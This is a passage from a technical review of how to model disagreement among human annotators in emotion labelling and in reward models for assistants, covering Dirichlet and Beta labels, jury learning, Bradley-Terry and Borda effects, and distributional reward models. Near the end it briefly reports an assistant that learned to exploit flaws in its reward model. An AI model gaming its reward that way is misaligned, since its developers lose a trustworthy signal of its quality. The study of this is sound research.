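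In an earlier experiment on IEMOCAP, reported in *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors*, a different method did best on each of three measures. Hard labels gave the best accuracy on utterances with a clear winning emotion (77.7%, against 72.3% for soft labels). Soft labels gave the lowest KL divergence from the annotators' votes (0.535 against 0.763). A combination of soft labels and a Dirichlet model was best at detecting utterances without a clear winning emotion.

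Some scores measure only whether a model predicts the amount of disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out that such scores can hide serious errors. If 20% of annotators see a positive emotion in a comment and the model predicts 80%, the predicted variance is exactly right, but the model has the majority wrong. Ni and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between predicted and actual shares.

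All of these scores depend on how well a few votes represent annotators in general. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a clip angry, the share among five of them would differ from 60% by an average of 17 percentage points, and the share among three by 23. A model that correctly predicted 60% would appear wrong by the same amounts on average.

### Beta distributions for continuous ratings

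When annotators rate valence or arousal on a continuous scale, researchers usually train models to predict the average rating. Pinitas and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, trained small neural networks to predict both the mean and the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings for each three-second window. They then converted these into a Beta distribution, which is a curve on a scale from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then:

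φ = μ(1 − μ) / σ² − 1

α = μφ

β = (1 − μ)φ

For a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, φ is 5, so α is 3 and β is 2, and the curve has a single broad hump. If the standard deviation is 0.4, φ is 0.5, so α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and the curve is U-shaped, with most ratings near the two ends of the scale. The formulas require σ² to be less than μ(1 − μ), a limit that ratings reach only if everyone chooses 0 or 1.

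A beta distribution's two parameters can't describe every kind of disagreement. If half the annotators rate a moment 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which makes both parameters about 2.6. The resulting curve peaks at 0.5, although no annotator gave that rating.

Pinitas and Maglogiannis tested their models on people who were not in the training data and scored the predictions with the concordance correlation. In SEWA, a collection of video chats with three annotators, the best models combining all channels reached 0.78 for average arousal and 0.65 for its standard deviation across annotators. In RECOLA, where six raters judged people working together remotely, the best figures were only 0.24 and 0.07, so the models could barely predict disagreement about arousal from the recordings.

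The baseline used a separate network to predict each property of the distribution, such as its median. The Beta approach did slightly better on the median for valence in RECOLA (0.48 against 0.44), but worse on the lower quartile for arousal in SEWA when both used only video (0.80 against 0.91). Neither could predict how lopsided the RECOLA ratings would be, with correlations close to zero. Three to six ratings are too few to show a distribution's shape clearly.

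### Telling a split vote from too few votes

A one-to-one split between two annotators and a five-to-five split between ten produce the same soft label, but the second is much stronger evidence that people in general are divided. A Dirichlet distribution can represent this difference. It has one parameter per emotion and describes how likely each possible set of vote shares is. The relative sizes of the parameters determine the expected shares. The sum of the parameters, called the concentration, determines how closely the actual shares are likely to match the expected ones.

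For example, annotators might choose between anger and sadness, with every possible split between the two considered equally likely before any votes. After one vote for each, there is a 95% probability that between 9% and 91% of all annotators would choose anger. After five votes for each, the range narrows to between 23% and 77%.

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) traces neural networks that output Dirichlet distributions to two 2018 papers, one by Malinin and Gales and one by Sensoy and colleagues. Both dealt with a model's own uncertainty when every training item has one correct label. In 2022, *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* adapted the idea to disagreement between annotators. However, its published loss averages over the votes, so an utterance with one vote each for anger and sadness has the same effect as an utterance with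 three votes each.

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, avoid this problem by training on the vote counts. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the exact votes:

P(votes) = [N! / ∏ nₖ!] × [Γ(S) / Γ(N + S)] × ∏ [Γ(nₖ + αₖ) / Γ(αₖ)]

Here nₖ is the number of votes for emotion k, N is the total number of votes, αₖ is the model's parameter for that emotion, S is the concentration, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

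Two models can both predict that ten annotators will, on average, split evenly between anger and sadness, but differ in the probability they give each result. With parameters of 1 and 1, a model gives every result from 10–0 to 0–10 the same probability, 9%. With parameters of 10 and 10, it gives a 5–5 split a probability of 20% and a 10–0 result only 0.5%. The first prediction suits a clip whose votes are hard to predict, and the second suits a clip that reliably divides people. KL divergence uses only the expected shares, so it gives both predictions the same score.

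Wang and colleagues tested the method on DFEW, a set of about 16,000 film clips with ten votes each on seven facial expressions. The baseline was the same model trained with KL divergence on the vote shares. Accuracy was almost the same (71.8% against 71.6%), and so was the distance from the human votes. The main gain was in calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which fell from 0.052 to 0.036. Four published models had calibration errors between 0.094 and 0.158, although two of them were more accurate. A separate output, trained to predict how much annotators would disagree, correlated at 0.52 with their actual disagreement.

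Every clip in DFEW has ten votes, so the experiment doesn't test the method on a mixture of items with many votes and items with few, where vote counts should help most. Even ten votes give only a rough estimate of the concentration. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, estimated and true concentrations had a rank correlation of 0.20 with five votes per clip and 0.41 with twenty. Many emotion datasets have only three to five votes per item.

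### Individual annotators and juries

Models of individual annotators also predict which annotators will disagree. Some have a separate output for each annotator, while others take the annotator's identity as an input along with the item. Both kinds can learn from data in which not every annotator labelled every item, because the loss counts only the annotators who labelled each item.

Chou trained a separate model on the labels of each of five IEMOCAP annotators, then trained a final layer to combine them. Each score was the average recall over four emotions, with the majority label counted as correct. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.575, and one trained on soft labels scored 0.571. The five annotator models together scored 0.602, and adding the majority-label and soft-label models raised this to 0.615. However, *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific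 Dirichlet Priors* cites an earlier study by Fayek and colleagues in which a group of annotator models performed about as well as one model trained on soft labels.

The individual models' scores varied widely. The model for the annotator who labelled the most clips (7,845) scored 0.597, while the model for an annotator who labelled only 422 scored 0.376. The second annotator mostly chose neutral, and that annotator's model recognised just 5% of sad clips. A shortage of labels doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the model for an annotator with 6,429 clips reached only 0.486. Scoring against the majority label also penalised any model that accurately reproduced an annotator's unusual labels.

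Expert panels tend to produce few labels per person. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated 360 chatbot replies each, fewer than the smallest set Chou used. One way to manage with less data is to share most of the network between annotators. The shared part learns how sadness sounds from everyone's labels, so each person's own labels are needed only to learn how that person differs.

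Once a model can predict individual annotators' judgments, its users can choose whose judgments to follow. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the user specifies the make-up of a panel. The system fills the panel with suitable annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would answer and combines the predictions. A developer could, for example, ask how a jury of four clinicians who put engagement first and two who put safety first would rate a reply.

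Specifying a jury makes the choice of judges explicit, whereas a majority vote depends on who happened to label the item. But the jury can include only the kinds of people in the training data, so one psychiatrist's habits might be taken to represent a whole clinical framework.

### The Learning With Disagreements shared task

Research teams compare these methods in a recurring competition called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which received submissions from 15 teams. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator chose, or both. None of the four datasets has emotion labels, but two cover sarcasm and irony, which also require annotators to judge a writer's attitude.

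The organisers used cross-entropy in earlier editions but replaced it because it can behave counterintuitively. For most unordered labels, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. For rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rated a reply 6 for sarcasm, a prediction of 5 has an error of one point and a prediction of 1 has an error of five.

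The table shows the best result for each dataset and, in brackets, the result of a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Lower figures are better, and distances cannot be compared across datasets.

| What annotators judged | Number of annotators | Distance from the label distribution | Error for individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
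| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

The two highest-ranked teams gave large language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these teams then combined the predicted labels into soft labels. All three top teams combined individual predictions in this way, which suggests that modelling individual annotators is useful even when only the overall spread matters. The winning team found that annotators' earlier labels helped a great deal, while demographic details such as age and gender hardly helped.

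On irony, the best prediction of the share of annotators who would say "yes" was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Each reply had only about five labels, so some of that error comes from chance differences in who labelled it.

The improvement over the baseline was much larger on the two datasets with four annotators, each of whom labelled all 500 items. These annotators also wrote explanations for their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations. The results may not carry over to datasets without them. The competition also didn't test predictions for new annotators, because every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

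### Whether language models reproduce human disagreement

If language models disagreed in the way people do, researchers could collect many answers from a model instead of hiring more annotators. Some evidence suggests that models have difficulty with the same texts as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators whose labels had not been used to decide which texts were ambiguous. In the studies with more reliable human labels, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable when people are divided. Stronger evidence is that small changes in the prompt altered most models' answers more often on texts that divided people.

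*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that four language models matched the spread of human emotion labels less closely than RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on GoEmotions. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labeled 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times. The study compared the spread of each model's answers with the human votes on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The four language models scored between 0.45 and 0.59, and RoBERTa scored 0.30. RoBERTa's answers also varied more in line with the human labels, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two amounts of variation, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the language models.

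The comparison may favour RoBERTa, which could have seen some of the test comments during training. Much of the gap has little to do with disagreement. On comments where all the annotators agreed, the language models scored between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Adjusting the models' outputs to correct their typical errors reduced the distance from the human votes by at most 14%.

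Repeated answers may also be a poor test of how well a model can predict human disagreement. Ni and colleagues tested language models on GoEmotions, hate speech and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared asking a model for its answer ten times with asking it once to estimate the proportion of annotators who would give a label. On items that strongly divided annotators, the direct estimate was closer to the human split than the repeated answers were in 98% of comparisons. Models may therefore be able to predict human disagreement better than the results of Inoshita and colleagues suggest.

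Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models trained on problems that have checkable answers. The reasoning models' estimates were closer to the split among human annotators in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on the most contested items. Training on problems with a single correct answer may make a model favor one answer too strongly. Reasoning itself wasn't necessarily harmful, since chat models' estimates for contested items improved in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering.

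## How a standard reward model treats contested comparisons

A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, even when the annotators it learned from split over which reply was better. If it learns from every vote, a 60/40 split produces only a small gap between the two replies' scores. But an assistant trained on those scores may still write the reply that 60% preferred nearly every time.

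### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), and d is the gap r(A) − r(B), then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A. That chance rises to 73% when A scores 1 point higher and 95% when A scores 3 points higher. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

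Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The probability of several independent votes is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise. If a share p of the votes went to A, the average loss per vote is:

loss = −p ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − p) ln P(B preferred to A)

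The slope of this loss with respect to d is P(A preferred to B) − p. It is zero when the model's probability equals the annotators' share, which happens at:

d = ln[p / (1 − p)]

For a 60/40 split, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority label, p becomes 1 and the loss always falls as the gap widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Training therefore pushes the scores apart without limit.

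In practice, developers limit score gaps by stopping training early or penalising large scores, and a reward model also generalises across similar pairs. Suppose 60% of experts prefer reply A to reply B in each of thousands of similar pairs, and three random experts label each pair by majority vote. Reply A then wins 65% of the labels, and a model that can't tell the pairs apart learns a score gap of 0.61. With five experts per pair, the gap is 0.77. With one, it is 0.41, so a majority vote exaggerates A's lead, and a larger panel exaggerates it more.

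Developers can mix labels to get the same effect as keeping every vote. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes a version of direct preference optimization that gives the recorded choice a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite choice a weight of ε. This sets the target preference probability to 1 − ε, so an ε of 0.4 suits a pair on which annotators split 60/40.

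A small gap is ambiguous, though. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) describes a task in which annotators pick the most and least intense of four tweets. If they disagree, the tweets get similar scores, as intended, because their intensity probably is similar. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives replies similar scores whenever the vote is split, whatever the reason. Its gap of 0.41 could mean that two replies are almost equally good, or that two schools of clinicians each strongly prefer a different one.

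### Why a narrow lead can decide almost every reply

If an assistant writes A with probability q and B otherwise, its average score is r(B) + q × d, where d = r(A) − r(B). This average rises with q whenever d is positive, so an assistant trained only to maximise the score should always write A, whether d is 0.41 or 41.

Developers usually keep the assistant close to the original model by subtracting a penalty from its reward. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from that model, the best strategy is to write A rather than B at the original odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the reward gap between the two replies. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, a gap of 0.41 and a β of 1 lead the assistant to write A 60% of the time, which matches the votes. With a β of 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant writes A 98% of the time.

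Selecting replies by score has a similar effect. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover had a model write 64 replies to each request and kept the one with the highest score. If half of all replies resembled A, half resembled B, and every reply like A outscored every reply like B, even if only slightly, a reply like B would be kept only if all 64 resembled B.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

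With more than two replies, the winner also depends on what else is in the set. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks replies by their Borda count, which is also the name of a voting rule:

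Borda count of a = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all n replies in the set, and a reply's comparison with itself counts as one half. The Borda count is therefore the average probability that annotators prefer a reply to the alternatives.

This is because raising a reply's score reduces the loss when the model predicts fewer wins than the reply actually had. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins match for every reply, apart from the effect of a small penalty that keeps scores finite. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so replies with more actual wins must have higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give any reply any score. In practice, these conditions hold only roughly.

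Suppose 60% of clinicians rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of the clinicians prefer A to B, the reward model ranks B first. Its best-fitting scores imply that about 58% prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Nobody ranks C first, but including it changes the result because B beats it every time. If the developer used majority labels instead, A would win both its comparisons and come first. Keeping all the votes instead of only the majority label can therefore change the winner as well as the size of the gap.

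### Strength of preference

A comparison records which reply an annotator prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of experts think A is better than B by 1 point, and 40% think B is better by 5. A standard reward model ranks A first because A wins 60% of the comparisons. But on average, the experts rate B higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits them slightly but could badly harm the students who need the money.

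Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average values. For example, if the 40% preferred B by only half a point, the votes would be the same, but A would be ahead by 0.4 points on average.

Averaging requires the strong assumption that a point means the same amount of value to every expert. One psychiatrist might use 1 and 5 freely, while another reserves them for extraordinary replies. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range would hide real differences in strength of preference, as it does with continuous traces. Tying points to outcomes, such as how many users go on to seek help, would still require the experts to agree on how to weigh those outcomes against the risk of harm. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

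Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that comparisons and averages rank replies in the same order if the noise in annotators' judgments is independent and has the same distribution for every reply, under mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Occasional misjudgments may fit that description, but the effect of a clinical framework that favours certain kinds of reply doesn't.

### Contested pairs in preference data

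*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how common contested comparisons are in two datasets of requests to AI assistants. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call one slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each reply in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and the paper infers preferences from the differences in ratings. It counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested.

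Three of the researchers looked for causes in 50 contested pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one pair. The most common was the length or detail of the replies, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format (20% and 32%) and requests with more than one reasonable interpretation (20% and 22%) were also common. In MultiPref, 20% of the pairs contained two replies that refused the request in different ways.

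Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotator error. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the requests and replies, so their categories can't fully establish this conclusion. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the replies, such as invented facts, but an annotator's misclick can't be detected from the text.

Repeat comparisons suggest that some splits between annotators arise because the same person may choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first judged one reply much better and 59% when they had judged it slightly better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator scored the same answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice,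 at 87 and 54.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested them on new pairs. The Bradley-Terry figures in the table are the model's average probability for the reply it scored higher. The regression models were trained to predict each reply's score from 1 to 5, and their figures are the average gap between predicted ratings.

| Model and training labels | Agreed preference | Agreed tie | Contested | Strongly contested |
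|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, majority | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.663 | 0.690 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, majority | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.718 | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
| HelpSteer2, regression, combined ratings | 0.811 | 0.412 | 0.706 | 0.834 |
| HelpSteer2, regression, all ratings | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.573 | 0.692 |

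In MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Its probabilities of 0.798 and 0.786 correspond to score gaps of about 1.37 and 1.30. With 178 contested pairs and 127 agreed ones, that difference could easily be due to chance. Training on all the votes made the model less confident about both kinds of pair but no better at telling them apart.

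The HelpSteer2 models distinguished slightly between contested and agreed pairs. For example, the regression models' reward gaps were 13% to 15% smaller for contested pairs. But this difference disappeared for strongly contested pairs, in which some annotators significantly preferred one reply and others significantly preferred the other.

All the models had smaller gaps for agreed ties, so they could partly detect replies of similar quality. Contested pairs are harder because the two replies may be very different, and the model has to predict from their text that people will disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap could flag contested pairs. Their single-score models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

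### What comparisons cancel

The annotators in these datasets were crowdworkers judging general requests, so the results may not carry over to experts judging emotional support. Much of the disagreement described in earlier sections also came from ratings, and comparisons eliminate part of it.

If some psychiatrists are consistently stricter than others by a constant amount, the difference cancels out when each psychiatrist compares both replies. A strict psychiatrist who gives A a 2 and B a 3 has the same preference as a lenient one who gives them a 4 and a 5. But if the lenient psychiatrist rated only A and the strict one only B, A would seem better by a point, although both prefer B.

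Differences in priorities don't cancel out. Suppose each psychiatrist scores a reply as w × safety + (1 − w) × warmth, where w is the weight they give to safety. If reply A is one point safer and reply B is one point warmer, A's score exceeds B's by w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. A psychiatrist with w = 0.7 prefers A by 0.4 points, while one with w = 0.3 prefers B by the same amount.

*Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) describes two clinical experts who chose opposite replies in a counselling conversation. One wanted the reply to guide the user gradually and not give an answer too early. The other worried about blurring the boundary between user and therapist.

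The three psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies contain both kinds of difference. Converting the scores into comparisons would remove the large gap between Rater A's and Rater C's average scores for boundaries. But Rater C gave nearly every reply a 2, so about 85% of Rater C's comparisons would be ties if the two scores in a pair were unrelated. The replies form 540 pairs, with both replies in a pair answering the same message, and the individual ratings would show how often the psychiatrists ranked the two replies in opposite orders.

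In another emotion task, annotators agreed little even after accounting for differences in their average ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations, which ignore these differences, were only 0.17 to 0.18 between their ratings, and −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 between their rankings of the eight models. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another gave no more for longer answers.

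### Ratings and comparisons from the same experts

Reviews of emotion research such as *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) cite arguments that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. The most direct test is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts, in three groups of five, both rate and compare Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and artistic conception. The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

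Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and measured agreement on the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31 for the converted ratings and 0.37 for the direct comparisons. All five experts agreed on 29% of pairs in the converted ratings and 42% in the direct comparisons, which still left at least one expert dissenting on more than half the pairs. Converting the ratings had already removed constant offsets, so the higher agreement in direct comparisons must have other causes, such as fewer ties or closer attention to small differences. The direct comparisons took about 108 of the 115 hours of annotation.

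Bansal and colleagues found much less consistency between the two formats for replies to general requests. Only 41% of the preferences inferred from ratings matched the direct comparisons, and about 33% would match by chance. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and only 14% of pairs had opposite preferences in the two formats. Different groups of 13 people gave the ratings and the comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues cite the result as coming from the same annotators. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between the people rather than the formats.

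Agreement among clinicians can also be low. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians compared replies from a model trained for therapeutic conversations with replies from the original model. Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference.

The trained model won most comparisons, which tends to lower kappa, but agreement also seems weak by other measures. Excluding ties, an individual clinician's overall preference matched the majority of the others 65.5% of the time. An AI judge that chose the trained model every time matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of questions. The clinicians could therefore agree on which model was generally better without agreeing much about individual replies.

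Agreement is higher when the replies differ more clearly in quality. For *PRMB* (2026), three licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy chose between a counsellor's reply and one written by a language model. All three made the same choice in 84% of 200 pairs. But each preferred the counsellor's reply at least 86% of the time, so much of this agreement could arise by chance. The published percentages imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.37.

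The six evaluators in *PanicToCalm* (2025) agreed at least moderately when they compared a counselling system for panic attacks with two weaker systems. They agreed less about empathy and understanding when they compared the system with GPT-4o, which performed about as well on empathy. Developers who compare two replies from the same capable assistant may also see less agreement.

### Random noise and patterned disagreement

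Reward models are fairly robust to random labeling errors. If everyone prefers response A to response B but a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln[(1 − ε) / ε]. This gap shrinks from 2.20 with 10% of labels flipped to 0.85 with 30%, but A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong.

Experiments broadly match this. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for one model, while another model required 33%. Noise can also reduce overconfidence. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping 30% of the labels in one dataset reduced calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086.

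As in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, disagreement that follows a pattern can do more damage than random disagreement. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested direct preference optimization with labels flipped either at random or according to reply length. Accuracy was 63.3% with clean labels and 57.0% with 40% flipped at random, but fell to 51.7% with only 10% flipped according to length. By contrast, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that three types of noise caused similar harm, so the kind of pattern probably matters. A clinical framework resembles the length-dependent flips because it changes an expert's choices whenever a particular feature, such as a disclaimer, is present or missing.

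Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model learns from two standards at once. Half the comparisons in their dataset were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the model's input did not indicate which standard applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on both standards scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons.

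The combined model was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness, not far below the helpfulness model's 72.6%. Pooling comparisons from safety-first and engagement-first psychiatrists could produce a similar compromise, in which the reward model sometimes gives the higher score to a warm reply that the safety-first psychiatrists would consider dangerous.

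## Reward models that represent disagreement

In a standard reward model, a small gap between two scores can mean either that annotators disagreed or that the two replies are equally good. Several research groups have tried to separate these cases. Some train distributional reward models, which output a range of possible scores for each reply. Others train several reward models and use the share of models that favour a reply to represent the share of annotators who favoured it.

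### A mean and a spread for each reply

In the simplest distributional design, which Siththaranjan and colleagues tested in 2023, the scores that different annotators would give a reply follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An annotator who compares replies A and B draws one score from each distribution and picks the reply with the higher score. The probability of picking A is then:

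P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the value in brackets is 0.71 and 76% of annotators should prefer A. With the same means but standard deviations of 4, the share falls to 57%. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical version, in which the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of scores, so the distribution can have more than one peak.

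They first checked the method on an artificial problem. The options were numbers between 0 and 1, and a hidden coin flip decided whether any option above 0.8 was worth double its number or nothing. The models correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

They then turned to their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To measure how much hidden information affected the votes, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between replies:

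r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the mixture. The model had therefore detected the mixture of standards without labels for it. The categorical version ranked the datasets in the same order, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the value for the mixture in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second, a developer with a single dataset would have little to compare its r² with.

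Predicting a distribution didn't by itself improve the ranking of replies. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored replies by their means, the two distributional models put a harmful answer above a safe one for 30.5% and 32.1% of the trick prompts, compared with 25.1% for the standard model. The distributional models did better only when the researchers scored each reply by a low point in its distribution.

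### What comparisons leave undetermined

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Multiplying all of them by 10 doesn't change any predicted vote, because the 10 cancels in the formula. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the predictions either.

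Applying the same stretch to every reply would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. But annotators compare only replies to the same message, so the stretch could differ between messages. A model could give replies about grief ten times the spread of replies about exam stress and fit the comparisons equally well. The problem is worse when a message has only one pair of replies, because the model must then estimate two means and two standard deviations from a single percentage. A neural network gives similar estimates for similar messages, which helps somewhat. Even so, the means and standard deviations in Fang and colleagues' plain Gaussian model were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information of its own.

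Their solution is to collect two yes-or-no labels for each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose a reply counts as acceptable if its score reaches a threshold τ₁ and as good if it reaches a higher threshold τ₂. If a share q₁ of annotators find it at least acceptable and a share q₂ find it good, then:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

μ = τ₁ + σ × Φ⁻¹(q₁)

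Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and converts a share back into a position on the curve. Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of clinicians find reply A at least acceptable and 16% find it good, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.50. If the shares for reply B are 60% and 40%, its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1.97. Clinicians who compared the two replies directly would split evenly, and that result would not show that most of them find A acceptable but not good, or that they disagree more about B.

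In the experiments, however, Fang and colleagues used models rather than people to produce the threshold labels. They took one quality score per reply from either Skywork, an existing reward model, or a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge, and set the thresholds at fixed points in the range of scores. These labels contain no information about how people differ. Human disagreement still enters the training data through the split votes on pairs, but some of the learned spread may reflect how hard the outside score was to predict.

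The extra labels also make the accuracy results harder to interpret. The table shows how often each model picked the better reply on two public benchmarks. All the models are based on Llama 3.2 3B, and the ranges cover three sources of threshold labels.

| Model | Trained on MultiPref, tested on RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3, tested on RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3, tested on PPE Preference |
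|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian with two thresholds | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% | 61.4% to 63.0% |

The plain Gaussian model did about as well as the Bradley-Terry models, and adding the thresholds improved it. But the thresholds also gave it extra labels for the quality of each reply, which the other models didn't have. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same labels would show how much of the gain comes from modelling the spread.

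Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small assistant. It improved steadily with the threshold versions. With the plain Gaussian model and the majority-label Bradley-Terry model, it soon got worse because it learned to exploit flaws in the reward. They measured improvement with another reward model, so these results don't show that people would prefer the assistant's replies.

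### Learning from the strength of preferences

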